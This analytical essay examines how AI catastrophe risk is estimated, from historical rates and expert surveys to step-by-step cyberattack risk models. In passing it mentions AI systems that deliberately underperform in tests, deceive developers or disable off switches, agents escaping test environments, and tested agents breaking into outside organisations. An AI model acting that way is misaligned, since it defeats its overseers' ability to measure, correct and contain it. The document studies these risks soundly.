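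Inductive estimates rely on a reference class of similar past cases. An insurer can predict a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, and choosing a different group might change the result by 20%. Choosing a reference class is harder for geopolitical events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro, forecasters could compare its exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

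For the earlier *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, collected death tolls from lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Events that killed ten times as large a share of humanity were roughly a tenth as common, so those that killed at least 10% occurred at a rate of about 0.2% a year. At that rate, there is a 5% chance of one from any cause in the next 25 years.

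The rate depends on which years an analyst counts. Steinhardt's full list, which goes back to before year 0, has only 17 events that killed 1% of humanity within a decade, so counting from year 0 gives a rate below 1% a year. He thinks this rate is lower because older records have gaps. No event since 1961 has killed 1% of humanity within ten years, but a quiet period that long would have about a one in four chance even at 2% a year, so it doesn't show that the rate has fallen.

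He also considered counting in doublings of world economic output instead of years. Output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between year 0 and 1900, so if catastrophes kept pace with doublings, each decade now should bring many more than a decade did in the past. He didn't see this in the data, but he left the question open. The same problem arises with Barwise's golfer, whose number of holes in one depends on how often she plays.

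None of the events on Steinhardt's list was caused by a new technology going wrong, which he counted as a reason to expect less danger from AI. But he also found that many past catastrophes involved either something that copied itself and that its victims had not adapted to, such as a new pathogen, or groups of people who coordinated to take land or power. AI systems can copy themselves, and could be trained to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. He therefore expected AI to add about 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years.

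The 5% comes from the historical record, but the 10 points are Steinhardt's own judgment, informed by a comparison with past causes. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because the historical data can't supply the part of the estimate that concerns AI. The historical rate still helps readers judge the size of that part, because it shows that Steinhardt thinks AI adds twice as much risk of such an event as all the traditional causes combined.

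Deductive estimates use a theory of how the world works. In one Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds, because he knows the man is searching six busts for a hidden jewel and knows which busts remain. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can similarly estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having observed one. They can use data on thousands of small impacts to estimate how frequency falls as energy rises, and physics to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture.

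AI risk has no such physical law. Some researchers have estimated when AI will match human abilities by assuming that it needs as much computation as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions far more tenuous than those about asteroids, and note that they don't address loss of control. Even Steinhardt's pattern for wars and epidemics fails for events that kill less than 1% of humanity. It predicts an event that kills 0.1% about every five years, but in his data one occurs about every twelve. Models that divide an attack into steps can also supply a theory, and their estimates depend on how well experts can judge each step.

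**Judgment.** Without past cases or a theory, forecasters give subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. For months, AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars) tried to persuade each other. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were:

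| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The higher estimates from AI experts are at least 100 times the lower estimates from superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor found that participants' written reasons contained the same kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as AI wiping out humanity by accident while cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They add that estimates may be too high because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it.

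These concerns also apply to the Delphi panel. Its members chose to answer a survey about AI risk and then rated the areas they specialised in. The researchers accept that these experts may be more worried than their colleagues and less accurate than trained forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median was about eight times the forecasters'. If the Delphi panel overestimated by the same factor, its 21.5% would become about 2.7%. This is only a rough illustration, since the tournament doesn't show which group was right.

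### What happens when nobody gives a number

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that giving a unique event a probability makes sense in principle, and refer readers to the blogger Scott Alexander's defence of the practice, which they say they largely agree with. They object that nobody currently has a good enough basis for this particular probability.

A government can't avoid acting on some estimate of a catastrophe's probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. The safeguard is worth buying if that chance is above 2%. An official who rejects it because the probability is unknown is acting as if the probability were below 2%, without having to defend that figure. This happens by default with a risk matrix, because unprecedented events go into the lowest band.

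In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader raised a related objection, asking how, if the forecasts are too unreliable to use, they could be confident that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader wanted those policies to also help if the risk is high. To choose such policies, officials need to know the range, and surveys of experts are one of the few ways to find it.

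A number is also easier to challenge than a word. The expert who counted $20 billion a year as a catastrophe revealed a weakness in the study's scale, and outsiders could see it because the researchers published sample comments with the results. If the same expert had rated fraud "high", nobody would have noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that report only an average. The Delphi study reports more than that, though its headline figures are still averages.

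Experts can also update numerical estimates. The panel answered before the AI break-ins of 2026, so the researchers could ask the same people again and measure how much the break-ins changed their views. The researchers suggest repeating the survey as AI develops.

Another comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that asteroid risk has a natural baseline, the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. AI has none, because people build it and companies already try to make their products controllable, so it is unclear what a probability of AI catastrophe assumes about everyone's efforts to prevent one. The Delphi study partly addresses this with two scenarios. Its probability for dangerous capabilities falls from 21.5% to 12% with mitigations, which a government can influence. But if each expert imagined different mitigations, the drop of about ten points can't be attributed to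 any particular policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an unexplained 21.5% is weak grounds for banning something, but it is much better grounds for funding further investigation, which costs little and would be worthwhile even at 2%. They also worry about how people interpret numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist. But if she had called herself an optimist without giving the number, people would not have known how high she thought the risk was.

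### Can forecasters show that they are good at this?

People trust weather forecasters partly because their records are good. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could establish skill at forecasting an event as rare as an AI catastrophe, so a record couldn't justify an estimate of AI risk that the forecaster can't explain.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one in a million chance. The second greatly exaggerates rare dangers, yet the two would earn almost the same scores because very few questions involve such small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and around a trillion with another.

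The figures are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of which have nothing to do with rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, the first scoring rule would reveal the difference after roughly a thousand questions. A simpler test, which needs even fewer, is to collect every event to which the second forecaster gave a 1% chance. If there were 300 and none happened, that would be evidence, by the rule of three, that 1% was too high.

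A forecaster can realistically answer a few hundred questions about rare events, such as whether particular dams, banks or governments will fail within a year, and the results can show whether they exaggerate small risks in general. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at judging such risks carries over to AI catastrophes. They say that if a forecaster with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, the record would be no reason to believe it. The problem is again the reference class, this time for the forecaster's skill instead of the event.

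The Space Shuttle is one case where people estimated the chance of an unprecedented accident and others could later check the estimates. The working engineers' estimate proved much closer than the managers'. But the engineers had test results and the records of thousands of earlier rockets, so their success has limited relevance to AI experts' estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest forecasting milestones in AI progress instead, such as test scores. These come often enough for forecasters to build a track record, but they can be hard to interpret. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, because exam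 scores don't even show whether AI can replace workers.

A simplified formula shows how far success with milestones could help with catastrophes. If a catastrophe requires AI to reach some dangerous capability first, then

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(catastrophe if the capability exists)

Milestone forecasts test the first factor, the chance that models gain a capability. Suppose forecasters gave a 30% chance that this would happen by 2030, and a 10% chance that it would then lead to a catastrophe. Their overall estimate would be 3%. If models gained the capability before 2030, the first factor would become 100% and the estimate would rise to 10%, even if the forecasters hadn't changed their minds about anything else. Forecasters who repeatedly underestimate AI progress are therefore likely to underestimate the danger, unless they overestimate the second factor by enough to make up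 for it.

The second factor, what happens once a dangerous model exists, depends on attackers, defences, laws and luck, and test scores provide almost no information about it. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that participants in the 2022 tournament reasoned least quantitatively about this factor. Predicting benchmark results well could therefore make someone much more credible about when a dangerous model will exist, but hardly more credible about what follows.

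The Delphi study's lower severity levels could provide a more direct test. The experts also gave probabilities for severe harm (up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion), which is more common than catastrophe. If those predictions prove accurate by 2030, the experts' figures for catastrophes will deserve more trust. Whoever judges the predictions would need to agree beforehand on whether to add up losses from several events and how to decide whether AI caused them, since the experts already disagreed about whether some domains had passed the threshold.

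The top level will also provide some evidence. The panel's probabilities under business as usual imply that, on average, at least 2.5 of the 24 domains will have a catastrophe by September 2030, even if catastrophes in different domains are linked. If none does, that will count against the panel's estimates, but perhaps only slightly, because the domains may be so closely linked that the most likely outcome is no catastrophe at all, with a small chance of one that counts in many domains at once.

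## Building a probability from steps: models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Criminals have been holding companies' data to ransom for years, and security firms know a good deal about how they get in, how often they fail and what their victims lose. Nobody has such records for attacks that use next year's AI models, but most of the steps will be the same, so an analyst can start from the known figures and estimate how much AI would change each one.

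The result is a risk model like those nuclear engineers use for core damage, with an estimate for each step in a chain of events. Critics can see which step a figure depends on and argue about that step, but the dispute over expert probabilities remains because experts still have to judge many of the steps.

### From a scenario to a number

In December 2025, researchers led by the organisation SaferAI published a method for modelling AI risks, together with its first large application. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

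The analyst first chooses scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a method. Murray and colleagues started from lists that allow 560 combinations, and kept the realistic ones that have been common in the past and where AI seems likely to help.

The second step is to break each scenario into parameters. For a crime, these are:

Expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

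The researchers also break the chance of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 goals, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. If the attacker needs every step, the analyst multiplies the steps' probabilities. If either of two independent routes is enough and the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are each route's chance of success.

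Deciding how finely to divide a chain is hard. Experts can judge a small step more easily, and the analyst can match it to a particular test of AI ability. But every division forces the analyst to name specific routes and leave others out, whereas an expert asked only whether a state's hackers would get in can draw on a general sense of how often they do. Experts may also imagine different routes for different steps, so the combined figure describes an attack nobody would carry out.

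Third, the analyst estimates every parameter for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. To test the expert review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch large errors, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

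The fourth step links each parameter to a measurement of AI ability. Reports of real incidents would be the most direct evidence, but there are too few, so the researchers used two sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid a reward. Neither tests skills such as deceiving employees, which matter a lot in some of the attacks.

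In the fifth step, experts estimate the value a parameter would take if criminals had full use of an AI system that can reliably solve problems up to a certain difficulty and nothing harder. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. The researchers skip any probability that is already 85% or more without AI, since AI could multiply it by at most 1.18.

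Finally, a computer simulation combines the answers. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. Using one expert at a time can give a much higher probability than averaging the experts at each step, because a pessimist tends to be pessimistic about every step. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a 10% chance and another gives each 50%. Averaging their answers step by step gives 30% for each step and 0.24% for the whole chain. Calculating the chain separately for each expert and then averaging gives about 1.6%, more than six times as much.

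### A small chain

The numbers in this example are invented. A hundred gangs each attack 200 small companies a year, and an attack has to succeed at four steps.

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gangs | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 300 |
| Gets into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Spreads through it | 50% | 60% |
| Steals the data | 50% | 60% |
| Encrypts the files | 60% | 70% |
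| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 7.6% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $120 million | $680 million |

The expected loss grows more than fivefold, although no input rises by more than half. Each change would probably look modest on its own. The same arithmetic helps defenders, because halving the chance of any one step halves the expected loss, and they can choose whichever step is cheapest to block.

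The example's result is a sum of money per year, not a likelihood band. The number of successful attacks rises from 600 to about 2,700, but both counts would be Very High, the top band on NIST's frequency scale, so a matrix would show no change in likelihood.

### Nine kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues graded attackers on a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from hobbyists (1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (5). They compared attackers with no useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with an AI system that could solve even the hardest test problems they had selected. The best models at the time solved 55% of the problems in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench.

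| Attack | Attacker level | Estimated loss with the AI of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email fraud | 1 | Largest rise |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Rise |
| Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | 2 | Rise |
| Flooding a service with traffic | 3 | Rise |
| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Rise |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Fall |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Rise |
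| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Rise |
| Espionage by a state | 5 | Fall |

The estimates were higher again for AI that could solve all the selected problems. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four main parameters explained most of the increase across the nine models. The attack steps that gained the most were getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, although this varied between models.

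Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of these models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to estimate the model's ten parameters at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 sets of estimates. According to Murray and colleagues, one model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and hacking.

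For the other eight, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying two estimates that are each 70% lower gives a product about 11 times lower, and the total risk from the human experts was in places more than ten times the simulated figure. If the human experts were right, the eight models without human estimates may considerably understate the effect of AI. But nobody knows whether they were right, and their estimates had problems too. One expert gave a value three times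 lower than the figure for a world without AI, and some gave narrow ranges even when their best guesses were far from everyone else's.

The two falls in the table are partly a product of the method. For quantities without a natural maximum, the researchers fit a curve whose average is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average ransom without AI is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $100,000 to $10 million. The formula gives $2.35 million. If a simulated expert then says that AI raises the most likely ransom to $1.1 million but gives a range of only $500,000 to $2 million, the average drops to $1.15 million. The expert thinks AI makes things slightly worse, and the model reports that the ransom has halved. The researchers found that their simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in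 this way. The simulated experts also argued that the AI tools of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is a more interesting reason for a fall, but the two effects are hard to separate.

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They publish the results so other experts can say where they disagree.

### Losses too rare to show up in a typical year

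The nine models estimate average losses, and a few extreme events can dominate an average. In the invented chain, the gangs succeed 600 times a year without AI and cause $120 million of damage. Suppose one success in 10,000 spreads uncontrollably around the world and costs $10 billion. Such an event would happen about once in 17 years, but it would add $600 million to the expected yearly loss, five times the damage from all the ordinary attacks.

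An expert asked to estimate the damage per attack, with a plausible range, is unlikely to include extreme losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think analysts should model these losses separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed some amount. Of the stated weaknesses, the omission of extreme losses is the most serious for a report on catastrophes, because catastrophes are extreme losses.

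### Steps that succeed together

Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer only if each probability already takes account of the steps before it. Five safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in 100,000 only if their failures are independent.

Now suppose that the safeguards share a weakness. In 5% of cases the AI system is far more capable than its developer's tests showed, and each safeguard then fails 90% of the time. In the other 95% of cases each fails about 5.8% of the time. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, so testing them one by one would not reveal the problem. But the chance that all five fail is now about 3%, roughly 3,000 times higher than if they failed independently.

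In this second case, the correct probabilities for the chain are 10%, 44%, 84%, 90% and 90%. The first failure makes it much more likely that the system is one of the dangerous ones, and a second makes it almost certain. Because each safeguard fails only one time in ten overall, it's easy to write 10% for all five steps instead.

Murray and colleagues guard against this by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. This works as long as the expert remembers that an attacker who has reached a step has passed all the earlier ones. An expert who considered only the previous step would estimate 10% for the first step and 44% for each of the next four, giving a result of 0.36%, an eighth of the correct figure.

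Linking every step to a test of the AI system's ability also helps account for steps that vary together, because that ability affects all of them. Analysts can add other shared causes to the model, such as the attacker's skill. For simplicity, the researchers left out more advanced statistical tools for handling this, and they don't model the likely link between the chance of success and the number of criminals who try.

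If testers fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or the system deliberately performs badly in tests, all nine models will give estimates that are too low, because they rely on its scores. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other parameter once the models include it. It works like an error in the reasoning behind a safety argument.

Ignoring dependence between steps is less dangerous in a model of ordinary crime, because someone may notice that the predicted number of successful attacks is far from the real number. A model of the safeguards against a catastrophe that has never happened can't be checked this way, because there is no observed total.

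### Bands with odds attached

A simpler kind of risk model has fewer steps and rougher numbers. Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI, a 2025 framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors, has three steps for estimating likelihood, as Murray and colleagues describe it:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors choose a likelihood level with defined odds. The levels are wide enough to span orders of magnitude, so assessors don't need an exact probability. A ten-level matrix then combines likelihood with severity, which runs from marginal to globally catastrophic.

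This is still a risk matrix, but it avoids the worst feature of the frequency scales, which is that they give an event the lowest rating just because it has no precedent. Assessors instead choose a level by reasoning about what would have to happen for the event to occur. Because each level has defined odds, two assessors who choose the same level are claiming roughly the same probability.

This approach loses precision. If assessors know each of the three factors only to within a factor of ten, say between 1% and 10%, their product could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. For an event nobody has seen, that range may fairly reflect what anyone knows, provided the assessors report all of it and not just the level in the middle. Murray and colleagues prefer a probability for each step of the attack. They also think the framework's systematic search for hazards could produce an overwhelming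 number of scenarios.

### Writing the catastrophe first

Each of these models starts from a scenario somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the main thing missing for advanced AI is the list of scenarios, and that analysts who rely on past events tend to assume nothing worse can happen.

The proposed solution is modelled on a US government programme for terrorism insurance. The programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning and spread radioactive caesium up to 10 kilometres downwind. No such attack has happened. The insurers had enough detail to look up the buildings and employees they covered and add up the damage, but the programme didn't ask how likely the attack was.

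Carpenter and colleagues would have an agency write scenarios like this for AI. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would then estimate each scenario's probability and cost. The agency would combine these estimates with those for real events, publish everything, and repeat the process with a new scenario. The writers and the underwriters should work independently, presumably because people who have invented a vivid disaster may overestimate its probability.

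The benefit can be put as a formula. Let λ be the yearly frequency of the imagined catastrophes, ξ their average cost, and π the share of this risk that an analyst would have noticed without the exercise. That analyst's estimate of the yearly loss is then too low by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

For example, if the scenarios together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion on average, they add $50 million to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who identifies only enough scenarios to account for a fifth of this underestimates the expected loss by $40 million a year.

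The formula's weak point is its assumption that the underwriters' estimates are correct on average. Carpenter and colleagues accept that without an observed catastrophe "there is no reality check", but they model the mistakes as random errors in the cost that cancel out. If the same story frightened all the underwriters, their errors would go in the same direction. The researchers discuss that case separately, because an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban something useful.

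The detail helps analysts estimate the damage, but they need a broader description of the event to estimate its probability. A bomb on that exact corner at that exact hour has practically no chance of happening, so giving each precise scenario its own probability would be another case of accident splitting.

### How an interval can be too narrow

A preprint posted in June 2026 applies step-by-step modelling to the loss of human control over advanced AI. It lists six threats, such as an AI system that deceives its developers or disables its off switch. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it, and each barrier has a probability of failing. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the threat gets through, and adding the results for all six threats gives the chance of losing control by 2070.

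The result was 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval would be narrow even for a forecast of common events, such as next year's car accidents. The expert estimates that the preprint cites for comparison range from 5% to 80%.

The interval is narrow because the simulation drew each of the 23 inputs independently from its own range, which for a barrier was typically about ten percentage points either side of the central value. High values for some inputs usually offset low values for others, so most of the uncertainty cancelled out. But inputs about the same technology and the same institutions could easily all be wrong in the same direction. The chance of losing control is 4.3% if every input is at the favourable end of its range and 30% if every input is at the unfavourable end. Even the preprint's own check, which moved only the six starting probabilities together, gave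 results from 8.2% to 17.9%, well outside the interval.

Many inputs were also not based on measurements. According to the notes for several barriers, no source gave the figure, and it was inferred from general remarks in the literature. The preprint cites its agreement with expert surveys as support, but some agreement was to be expected because its inputs came partly from those surveys.

The interval measures how much the result changes when the chosen inputs vary slightly. It leaves out the chance that the six threats are the wrong ones, that the barriers fail together, or that the input ranges are guesses. A reader who saw only "11.3% to 14.4%" might conclude that the risk of losing control of AI is among the better-understood dangers.

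### Known crimes and unknown catastrophes

Omitting routes to harm lowers most such estimates. Engineers who build these models can include a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm happens in some way not on the diagram. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity but acknowledge that they haven't covered every path. If the listed routes to a disaster together have a 4% chance and an independent route that nobody thought of has a 5% chance, the real chance is almost 9%. The missing route would fall under Kaplan and Garrick's row called "other".

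Other simplifications in the cyber models push the estimates up. The researchers assume that criminals can use an AI system's full abilities despite its safeguards, and they don't model how defenders might respond with AI of their own. Nobody can tell yet whether these errors are larger than the ones that push the estimates down.

For an established crime, people may eventually be able to check whether a model's predictions were right. One of the ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out many more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to see. They also want to register predictions before running experiments that compare attackers with and without AI. It will be hard to tell what caused any change in damage, because AI, crime and defences all change at once.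 Still, if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and it didn't happen, that would be strong evidence against the model.

The method best suits harms like these, where AI adds to crimes that are already common and whose losses are recorded. The researchers favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, so the nine models provide little evidence of how well the approach would handle an unprecedented event.

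These models are hard to apply when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the equipment in a uranium processing plant. If no such attacks happen today, the number of attackers and the number of attempts are both zero, and multiplying zero by any increase gives zero. An analyst has to get the absolute numbers some other way. The baseline is a little easier to estimate for biological weapons, because the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on it, but fewer people are expert in both biology and AI.

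In December 2025 Murray and colleagues thought that wholly new combinations, such as an AI agent as the attacker, were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Within eight months, AI agents being tested had broken into several outside organisations that no person had chosen as targets. The judgment may well hold up in terms of financial losses, because the damage was slight. But all nine models start from a number of human attackers, so none of them could represent these events.

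The method is least suited to loss of control. There is no baseline without AI to compare against, and it isn't clear what would count as one attempt. Scores on hacking problems measure what a system can do, but much of the uncertainty is about whether it would try. Murray and colleagues still hope to extend their approach to loss of control, because it also involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm.

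Developers can already measure some of those steps, such as how often monitoring catches an agent that tries to leave its test environment or how quickly staff shut it down, and use the results to estimate that part of the chain. The steps after an escape, in which a system would have to gain lasting power and keep it, have no such data. An analyst could publish the first part as a number and the second as a list of things that would have to go wrong, without combining them into one probability.
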